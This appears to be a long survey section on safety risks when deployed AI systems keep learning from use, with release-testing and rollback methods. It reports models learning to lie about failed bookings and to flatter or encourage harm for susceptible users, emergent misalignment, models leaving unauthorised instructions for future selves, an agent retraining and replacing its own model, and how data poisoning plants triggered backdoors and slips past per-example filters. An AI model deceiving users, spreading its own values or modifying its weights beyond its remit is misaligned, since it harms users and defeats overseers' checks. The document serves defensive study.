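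In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the simulated user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear it.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy task reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged only them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The average reward explains why the group's small size offers little protection:

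$$J = 0.98\, J_{\text{others}} + 0.02\, J_{\text{susceptible}}.$$

A model that can tell the groups apart can raise the second term without lowering the first. If approval among susceptible users rises from 50% to 90%, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, which looks like a small improvement. Reviewers who read 500 random conversations would see only about ten with susceptible users.

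Neither safeguard reliably prevented the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples barely reduced it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, although the model did better on safety tests. Removing conversations that another AI judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge did not catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

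These experiments show that training can find susceptible users, but they don't measure how common such users are among real people. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and designed simulated users who would reward bad behaviour. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion weights, and are now old.

Later evidence from real users supports part of the concern. Meta's test showed that a chatbot can learn empty behaviour from users' reactions, the GPT-4o update showed that ratings can contribute to flattery in a major product, and the Claude ratings showed that people often approve of risky conversations. None of the three shows a deployed model singling out a susceptible minority. The developer of the invented assistant could check for this by finding the users whose approval rose most after an update and comparing the updated model's answers to them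 with the reference checkpoint's answers.

### When the model changes its own data

Even accurate feedback can mislead if earlier versions of the model helped to produce it, as when the invented assistant makes the library popular by recommending it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory of models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. In one of its examples, a bank expects a customer to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

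Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that appear once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. If $\ell$ is the loss on an example $z$, each retraining finds the best model for the data that its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Three numbers determine whether the theory guarantees that retraining will reach such a point. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the weights change by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards around its best value. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much a change in the data can change the gradient. Retraining converges if

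$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, give the corresponding bound on the distance to the stable point, $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, after $k$ retrainings:

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\|.$$

Suppose the invented assistant recommends a library in some percentage of suitable projects, and its developer retrains it to match the percentage of projects that use the library. With squared error as the loss, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the factor is $\varepsilon$. The stable value is 40%, and the assistant starts at 48%. The factor is 0.5 if each extra percentage point of recommendations raises the library's use by half a point, and 1.2 if it raises use by 1.2 points.

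| | Recommendations, factor 0.5 | Gap | Recommendations, factor 1.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48% | 8 | 48% | 8 |
| After one retraining | 44% | 4 | 49.6% | 9.6 |
| After two retrainings | 42% | 2 | 51.5% | 11.5 |

With a factor of 1.2, the gap would keep growing until the assistant recommended the library in every suitable project. A factor of 1 or more doesn't always make the gap grow, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge in such cases.

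These results describe periodic retraining, and the condition does not include the interval between updates. In the library example, more frequent updates would let the gap shrink or grow faster, if programmers changed their habits quickly enough, but would not change its direction. A developer who retrains every 90 days has more time to notice the trend, but can see it only by comparing several releases.

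The condition is hard to check for a language model because its loss is not convex in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) eases this problem by requiring the loss to have curvature in the model's predictions instead, as common losses such as squared error do. The developer would still have to measure how strongly users respond to the model.

Keeping older data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. For example, when a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers go there and fill it, so the app's errors alternate in direction. If each error is 1.2 times the last with the opposite sign, an error of 8 becomes −9.6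 and then 11.5. Training equally on the two latest datasets instead gives 8, −9.6, 1.0, 5.2, −3.7 and −0.9, so the errors shrink towards zero. This averaging would not fix the library example, where all the errors are in the same direction. It also conflicts with Cursor's need for data from the current checkpoint, so a developer who uses a policy gradient can't simply add old reactions to the batch.

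### Why a stable model may be a bad one

In the first version of the library example, only 20% of projects would use the library if the assistant never recommended it. Retraining settles at 40%, where the assistant's recommendations match actual use exactly, but this match does not measure the library's quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model produces give no reason to change it.

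Retraining can even lead steadily to the worst possible model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem where this happens whenever $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, although retraining converges. Their mathematics can describe how much the invented assistant explains its code. Let $\theta$ be the amount of explanation, from 0 to 1, and $z$ how much users make use of it. Explanations help in proportion to their use but take time to read, so the loss is

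$$\ell = -\theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2.$$

Users adapt to what they receive, so that $z = 0.75\,\theta$. Full explanations, with $\theta = 1$, therefore give $z = 0.75$ and a loss of −0.25, the best possible result. But for users at $z = 0.75$, the best amount of explanation is 0.75, and the developer, testing on existing data, expects the loss to improve to −0.28. After the release, users make less use of the shorter explanations, and the loss rises to −0.14. The next retraining cuts the explanations again. Repeated retraining moves toward giving no explanations, with a loss of zero, the worst possible result, although each new version appears better in tests on current data.

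Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects into learning, which fits the model to current data, and steering, which changes the data. In the first retraining, learning lowers the loss by 0.03 and steering raises it by 0.14. Steering can also lower the measured loss while leaving people worse off, for example if users come to depend on a chatbot's praise and so rate the chatbot more highly.

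Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the model changes the data and then choosing a model that accounts for those changes. The developer could give two randomly chosen groups of users different amounts of explanation for several months. Comparing the groups after both had adapted would show that full explanations worked better, which a test on the current data could not show. This method works less well for the library, because programmers in different groups share public code and advise one another. The assistant's recommendations to one group would also change what the other group uses, so the comparison would probably understate the assistant's influence.

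## Unintended changes and hostile data

The developer of the invented assistant tests each update on 2,000 harmful requests and compares the updated model's answers to a standard set of requests with the reference checkpoint's answers. An update can pass both tests and still change the assistant's behavior in situations neither test covers. Training can cause such changes by accident, or someone can cause them deliberately through the data they supply.

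### How an update passes its tests and changes something else

The adapter described earlier has 256,000 adjustable numbers for a single weight matrix. For small updates, keeping one test result unchanged rules out at most one direction in which those numbers can change. Keeping 2,000 results unchanged therefore leaves at least 254,000 directions in which training can change the adapter without affecting any of those results.

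Tests are more informative than this count suggests, because a network's behaviours are linked. A model that refuses 2,000 varied requests for malware will probably refuse the next one too. But because of the same links, training on one behaviour can alter another. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this propensity cross-contamination, and they point out that ordinary use, as well as deliberate manipulation, can lead to harmful changes. In one of their hypothetical cases, a coding system helps a security researcher with legitimate work and becomes fluent in attack techniques as a side effect.

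### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

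Later work suggests this result depends heavily on the model and the amount of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both among the largest. The models learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Where a developer couldn't choose an earlier checkpoint, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

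Early stopping is harder to apply to online adaptation because the training has no planned end. Each of the invented assistant's 432 updates may be short, but together they could train it on one kind of work for much longer than a single cautious fine-tuning run would.

A single misalignment rate can also hide a large change in one behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. The increase in deception was particularly consistent, and some models with low overall rates had large shifts in individual behaviours. Suppose the invented assistant's developer tests ten kinds of misbehaviour equally often and finds each in 2% of answers. If deception rises to 20% and the rest stay the same, the overall rate is only 3.8%, which would pass a 5% limit.

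*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship. The second study trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so it can't separate the effect of size from variation between runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment also varies between test questions. A model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning partly predicted its scores afterwards, which might help developers decide what to test most.

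Some remedies for misbehaviour make it harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews evidence that three remedies used in production reduce misbehaviour, but that certain cues, including harmless prompts, still trigger some of it. The updated model would score well on a safety test without those cues.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless unintended change in ChatGPT. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, the company traced the pattern to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of other ChatGPT responses.

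In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problems. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt.

OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common, some of the model's outputs became examples for later fine-tuning, and those examples made the words more common still. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its outputs mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4's, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning the creatures to its coding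 tool, Codex.

A reward applied only in some contexts can therefore change a model's behavior in others. OpenAI's evidence for this spread is strong because it tracked the words during training both with and without the prompt. But words are unusually easy to track, and a slight loss of honesty could not be found by searching for a word.

### Three routes to changed values

These cases concern behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways an agent's underlying goals and values could change too.

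First, an agent's job can change it. An agent that learns mainly from its work will come to resemble the kind of agent that does well at that work. People in sales often become better at manipulation, and people paid for attention may drift towards content that attracts attention, whether or not the content is true. The post cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an agent learned through training to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. It also suggests that jobs lasting weeks may favour agents that plan towards distant outcomes.

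Some of this has been observed. Models rewarded for simulated users' approval learned to lie about failed bookings, as the previous section described. In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour learned in one setting can appear in others. None of these results shows a deployed system acquiring lasting new values from the tasks it performs.

Reflection is a more speculative route to unintended change. The researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might decide that they all amount to maximising welfare, and then start to care about animals or conclude that killing everyone would be justified because it would end suffering.

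This process could begin when two of an assistant's goals conflict. For example, a user might ask an assistant that is meant to be both helpful and honest to hide a fault from a customer. If the assistant decides that helpfulness comes first and saves that conclusion in its notes, later sessions could apply it to other cases. Developers may also invite such reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and act. Unfamiliar situations and changes in the agent's beliefs about the world could prompt it too. For example, an agent that values conscious welfare might stop believing in consciousness.

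A static model loses these conclusions when the session ends, while a system with lasting memory can keep them. So far the argument rests on reasoning and human examples, and according to the post, several other researchers disagree with its account of what would trigger the process.

The third route is spread between copies of a system through shared notes or weights. The post draws on researcher Alex Mallen's argument that a copy that comes to want long-term influence has a reason to pass that value on, whereas a copy that only wants to finish today's task does not. Values that favor long-term influence would therefore be overrepresented among those that spread, and Mallen considers most of them dangerous.

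Parts of this route have already occurred. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to start them in new conversations and post prompts that recreate them. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into summaries that later contexts inherited. In the experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents became less safe as they accumulated experience in memory, and some used shortcuts that their memories associated with success. One agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60, so a particular incident may matter more than the amount of memory. These cases show that text can carry bad behaviour forward, but whether values that favour their own spread would become dominant among many copies is still conjecture.

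The three routes could also reinforce one another. An agent might learn a bad habit at work, turn it into a general goal through reflection, and pass the goal on through shared memory.

### Whether a trained character holds

Despite the worries it raises, the post expresses cautious optimism that character training will become harder for later training to override. Character training teaches a model a stable set of values and ways of acting. If good values are deep enough, reflection may never displace them. Developers could also repeat a little character training before deploying each new version.

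*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how well such training carries over. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. They then compared several kinds of further training.

| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
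|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This data still worked as well as 28 times as much text written to resemble the test, and it produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits, so it mostly made the test less useful as a warning.

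Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so its rewards supported the character the model had already learned. A coding assistant's users may reward behavior that conflicts with that character. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

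The improvement from alignment training can also be limited to narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues report that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone after training on situations like the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the fictional scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good character depended partly on the name.

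The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical alignment training to two models that had been trained on different documents about their intended behaviour, and the models ended up with different values. Each update to an adapting system changes the starting point for the next, so character training that worked on the reference checkpoint may work differently on the 300th version. Even a good starting model may not prevent later misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study that compared four sets of pre-training data. Narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment after all four, including the one that had led to the least misalignment beforehand.

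The paper's suggestion would be practical for the developer of the invented assistant. Adding three million tokens of advice data to each of 432 updates would take 1.3 billion tokens over 90 days, while Cursor processes billions in a single cycle. The evidence gives some reason to expect protection against accidental side effects, but much less reason to expect that character training would withstand months of rewards for bad behaviour.

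### Data meant to do harm

Some users will deliberately try to teach a system bad behaviour. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and sexist messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is a weaker example of hostile training than its reputation suggests, because some of its worst posts only repeated what users had told it to repeat, which a static chatbot could also have done. But the episode showed how quickly strangers would try to exploit a public system.

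Data poisoning can be much less visible. An attacker adds examples to the training data so that the model learns a chosen behaviour. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a name. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reported that larger models were significantly more susceptible, even when they saw very little harmful data.

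Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless data from other users can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

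| Behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | A prompt that asks only for a passing grade | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads other digits as a 7 | A white patch on the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row is the most relevant to safety, and its effect is the smallest. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of minor tasks. They were swapped with clean examples, keeping the total number of examples the same. Under the same prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of test questions. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the trained model's misalignment rate was 4.5%, so a test without the trigger would have found almost nothing.

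To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so either could account for the hidden trait. The model more easily learns to link the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the trigger.

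A simple regression model expresses this idea. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in conversations containing the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 3\%$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but it does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

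The experiments used two small language models, an image classifier, and poisoned data that the researchers constructed, and they have not shown the effect in a deployed system. Online adaptation still provides the conditions for it, because thousands of ordinary users supply clean examples of the same tasks. The invented assistant's developer could train a test copy on one customer's data and find no change, yet the same data could plant a backdoor once mixed with everyone else's.

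Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from. Removing the names eliminated the German answers in all nine settings they tried. They haven't tested this as a defence, though, and it would be hard to use in a coding assistant, which often needs project and file names.

### Why single examples are hard to judge

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out another advantage for attackers. A provider's filters can examine a customer's entire fine-tuning dataset at once, but an adapting agent may receive the same examples one at a time.

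Suppose a filter gives each of the invented assistant's interactions a suspicion score. Ordinary interactions average 0 and hostile ones average 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the filter rejects scores above 3, it will stop about one in 300 hostile interactions, along with 135 ordinary ones a day. But the average score of 400 hostile interactions would be about 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, which is six standard errors above the average for ordinary interactions. The hostile interactions are therefore easy to detect as a group, even though the filter misses almost all of them individually.

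However, the developer has to know which examples belong together. If the 400 were mixed into a day's 100,000 interactions, they would raise the overall average by 0.0012, well within chance variation. Grouping interactions by account or project can eventually reveal the pattern. If one account sends 20 hostile examples a day, its average will take about nine days to reach four standard errors above normal. By then the assistant will have been updated about 43 times, once every five hours, and each update will have trained it on some of the hostile examples.

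Periodic retraining has an advantage here, because the developer can examine 90 days of data before training on any of it. This screening does not guarantee that the training will be safe. Clarke's experiments show that a group of examples that does little by itself may have a large effect in combination with others, so the developer has to consider the whole mixture.

### Agents that retrained their own model

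All these safeguards depend on updates passing through the developer's training process. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on September 16, 2026, the security company Irregular tested what happens when an agent can start an update itself. One open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right.

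The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to training tools and the model's weights, and could deploy a new version. It concluded that the model was the cause, fine-tuned it and replaced the shared copy, which changed both the application and every future instance of the agent.

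Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and weights available, and less often when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the full update less reliably. Retraining was a reasonable way to do what the researchers had asked, so the result can be explained without hidden goals or a wish for self-preservation.

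Updates could still have serious side effects. In further demonstrations, Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. It also showed that an agent's retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. These changes affected every service that used the shared model.

A developer might reasonably allow an agent to run training jobs and deploy software without realising that together these permissions let it replace its own model. Irregular recommends separate rules for whether an agent may modify the model and how people evaluate and approve the result. An agent that maintains ordinary application code rarely needs write access to its own weights, and without that access it cannot replace them.

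## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

Even when every update passes through the developer's own training process, someone has to decide whether it is fit for users. The developer of the hypothetical assistant needs a routine that can test an update within hours, and a way to withdraw the update if the test missed a problem.

### Why test results expire

Testing a model before release makes sense if users will get the model that was tested. Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, imagines a case where they don't in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). CodeBot, a coding assistant, passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them really are security professionals. CodeBot learns that people who object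 are usually honest, so it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it, and after six months the test report no longer describes the model in use.

Barez suggests that test reports should state how long they remain valid, and that a set amount of drift should trigger new tests. If each update raises the invented assistant's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 0.01 percentage points, a finding that the rate is below 2% holds for 100 updates, or three weeks. But nobody knows the rate of drift in advance.

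Test results can also become outdated while the model's weights stay fixed. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) measured sycophancy in personal assistants and found an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Tests with an empty memory therefore show how an assistant behaves for a new user, but may be a poor guide to how it behaves after months of use.

Safety training used to be among the last changes made to a model before people used it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release removes it. An article in Lawfare warns that behaviour a developer has removed may re-emerge through use. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, but an agent that keeps learning can learn the same material after release.

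### A release procedure

The developer can still hold one version fixed for long enough to examine it:

1. **Freeze a candidate.** Copy everything that affects its answers, including weights, system prompt, shared notes and tools, and switch learning off in the copy.
2. **Run the release gate.** Give the same tests to the candidate, the version in service and the reference checkpoint. If the candidate fails, the version in service stays.
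3. **Expose a few users.** Give the candidate to a randomly chosen 5%.
4. **Compare the groups.** Look at complaints, errors and blocked actions, and read a sample of answers.
5. **Widen the release.** Move to 25% of users, then to everyone.
6. **Monitor, and roll back on set triggers.** One unconfirmed deletion of a live database might be enough. Writing the triggers down beforehand saves an argument during the incident.

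Each stage has to last long enough to reveal problems. Suppose 2% of interactions normally lead to a complaint, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if the candidate doubles that rate. This takes about 390 interactions. With 100,000 interactions a day, a 5% group reaches that number in just under two hours. A 1% group takes more than nine hours, which is longer than the five-hour cycle, so a developer who wants to start with a 1% group has to update less often.

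Live exposure also reveals little about rare harms. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the 5% group sends about one harmful request every five hours. And users won't complain about faults they enjoy, as the GPT-4o release showed. The gate therefore has to test for both kinds of problem.

### How many prompts a gate needs

Suppose the reference checkpoint complies with 1% of harmful requests, and the gate should raise an alarm if a candidate complies with more. Two errors are possible. The gate may stop a candidate that is no worse, or it may pass one that is. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, the number of prompts needed to detect a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is approximately

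$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2.$$

| Rise in harmful compliance | Prompts needed | Gates needed at 800 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | about 240 | 1 |
| 1% to 2% | about 800 | 1 |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 2,800 | 4 |
| 1% to 1.1% | about 63,000 | 79 |

A single gate is too small to detect the rise in the last row. If the rise persists, the developer can pool the results of 79 successive gates, which takes about 16 days at five-hour intervals. The prompts also have to be independent. Twenty rewordings of each of 40 requests make 800 prompts, but if the assistant treats all versions of a request alike, they provide only as much information as 40 prompts.

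Passing this gate is weaker evidence than passing the safety test described earlier, which required an upper bound below the limit. With 800 prompts, the alarm goes off at roughly 13 compliant answers. A candidate that complies 12 times passes, although its true compliance rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%.

A gate every five hours means 144 gates in 30 days. Even if no update ever makes the assistant worse, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about seven false alarms. Each does little harm if the developer skips the update, but people who see seven a month may start to ignore them. One remedy is to run a second test with 2,400 fresh prompts after each alarm and block the update only if it fails both tests. False alarms then fall to about one in three months. The larger test detects a doubled rate 99% of the time, so the overall chance of detecting one drops only from 80% to 79%.

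Sequential testing saves prompts by stopping once the evidence is clear. In Abraham Wald's version, the score starts at zero. Each compliant answer adds $\ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693$, and each refusal subtracts 0.0102. The candidate fails if the score reaches 2.77 and passes if it reaches −1.56. These limits give the same 5% and 20% error rates as before, but the test needs only about 430 prompts on average if the true rate is 1%, and 490 if it is 2%. A candidate that refuses everything passes after 154 prompts. The limits have to be designed for repeated checking, because a developer who applies an ordinary test after every prompt and stops at the first significant result will get far more than 5% false alarms.

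### When the system learns from its tests

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that a model may adapt to repeated evaluations, especially if their results feed back into its training. Even without direct feedback, CodeBot might learn to be cautious when questions are formal and systematic but behave differently with ordinary users, so the test would not measure how it behaves with them.

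The developer can easily prevent some of this by running the gate on the frozen copy, deleting its memories of the test and keeping the test prompts out of the training data. The bias from selecting versions by their test scores is harder to avoid. Suppose 432 versions all comply with exactly 1% of harmful requests. By chance alone, about one of them will comply with no more than one of 800 test prompts, and a developer who picks the version with the best score will wrongly think it is exceptionally safe. Testing that version on reserved prompts that play no part in routine decisions gives a fairer estimate.

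The same talk suggests metamorphic tests, which check whether a system's answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws both day and night, even after the laws change. The invented assistant should refuse to write a password stealer whether the request is in English or Portuguese. A program can generate such pairs quickly, but an assistant that wrote the password stealer in both languages would also pass, because its answers would be consistent. The talk noted in 2025 that nobody had yet applied these tests to continual learning, and that they would probably not be enough.

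### Gates that approve worse updates

A large test can still measure the wrong thing. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that must reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four candidate updates earned the same reward in the same number of steps, but two of them displaced the sushi. A gate that receives only the reward and the number of steps would accept or reject all four together, whatever its threshold.

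Duan and colleagues' gate searches for an alternative update with identical scores but visibly different behaviour. It runs both updates from the same saved state and asks a language model which is less safe, presenting them in both orders because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. If the search finds no suitable alternative, the gate leaves the agent unchanged. In a test of 464 simple programs over ten rounds of self-updating, 30.39% got worse at some point with the ordinary gate, compared with 0.43% (two programs) with Duan and colleagues' gate. Their gate still kept about 90% of the safe updates.

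The benefit was much smaller for written memories in customer service, where policy violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. Strong judges also had little to gain on the simple programs. Claude Opus 5 already separated harmful updates from safe ones almost perfectly when it saw each one's full behaviour alone. Most of the advantage may therefore come from examining what the updated agent does instead of its score. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) also has agents keep a proposed lesson only after it passes a verifier, partly to avoid failing tasks they had already solved.

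Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, tested gates on sequences of weight updates. They trained two driving planners on seven groups of recorded traffic situations, one after another, and compared each updated version with the one originally in service. One test measured how far the planned path was from a human driver's. A second test, which took more computation, let the planner drive in simulation. For one planner, PlanTF, the first test rated six of 12 final versions better than the original, but all 12 scored lower than the original in simulation.

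Their results also show how a small test can mislead. On 56 simulated scenarios, the second planner scored 0.823 before updates with replay and 0.828 after, which suggests the updates did no harm. On 630 scenarios, its score fell from 0.851 to 0.820. Li and colleagues calculated that detecting a change of 0.05 in this planner would take about 440 scenarios.

An update can change many individual results without changing the average much. In the main PlanTF runs, a typical update changed the result on 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group it was training on, while the overall pass rate fell by at most six percentage points. Users may care more about a new failure on a familiar task than an unexpected success elsewhere, so the gate should count the cases that used to pass and now fail, as well as checking the average. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two runs of the same method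 that differed only in random seed disagreed on four to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

In the main experiments, no sequence of updates made the planner drive measurably better than the original. This suggests that a gate should require evidence of improvement, because an update that brings none still carries risk. The result does not show that driving systems cannot learn from use, since the updates were offline and the stream was simulated.

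### What rollback can and cannot undo

Withdrawing an update by restoring only the weights pairs old weights with newer saved data, a combination that nobody has tested. If the invented assistant returns to Monday's weights on Thursday but keeps Thursday's notes, those notes may contain lessons that the faulty version wrote. Restoring Monday's notes too would erase three days of legitimate notes.

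The developer therefore has to save the weights, adapters, notes, system prompt, guard, permissions and tools together, and mark each later note with the version that wrote it. Before each update, Duan and colleagues store a record linking the earlier state to the candidate, its test results and the thresholds in force. After a violation, their system restores the earlier state and repeats the checks before the agent resumes work. Storage is rarely a problem, since a model with 30 billion weights takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and all 432 versions from 90 days would fit in 26 terabytes.

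If the fault lies in one note, the developer may not need to restore everything. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates the effect of a single memory by comparing runs that differ only in that memory. It checks whether the agent's next action changes, and then whether that change affects security or task success. The developer could use this comparison to identify a harmful note and remove only that one, though testing each suspected note requires extra runs.

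Returning to the version just before the faulty one may not be safe. When a fault has built up over many updates, the previous checkpoint has most of it too, so the developer should return to the last version that passed a full set of tests. The developer should also check the data queued for the next update, because it probably includes feedback on the faulty version, and training on that feedback could bring the fault back.

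*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, lists other options when no good version is available, such as taking the system offline or filtering its inputs and outputs. It also warns that personal data can survive in backups and in the weights themselves, so a saved state may contain details that a user has since asked the developer to delete. The developer has to keep a list of deletions and reapply it after every restoration, but old weights trained on the deleted details may still contain them.

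Rolling back an update changes only the system. It does not restore a deleted database or remove insecure code from projects that adopted it, and users who depend on a library the assistant recommended will keep using it.

### Testing where a system is heading

Testing updates every five hours before releasing them is feasible when all users share the same weights, but not when each of 10,000 users has an assistant with its own memory that changes after every conversation. For such systems, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing trajectories, meaning how a system's behaviour changes as it gains experience.

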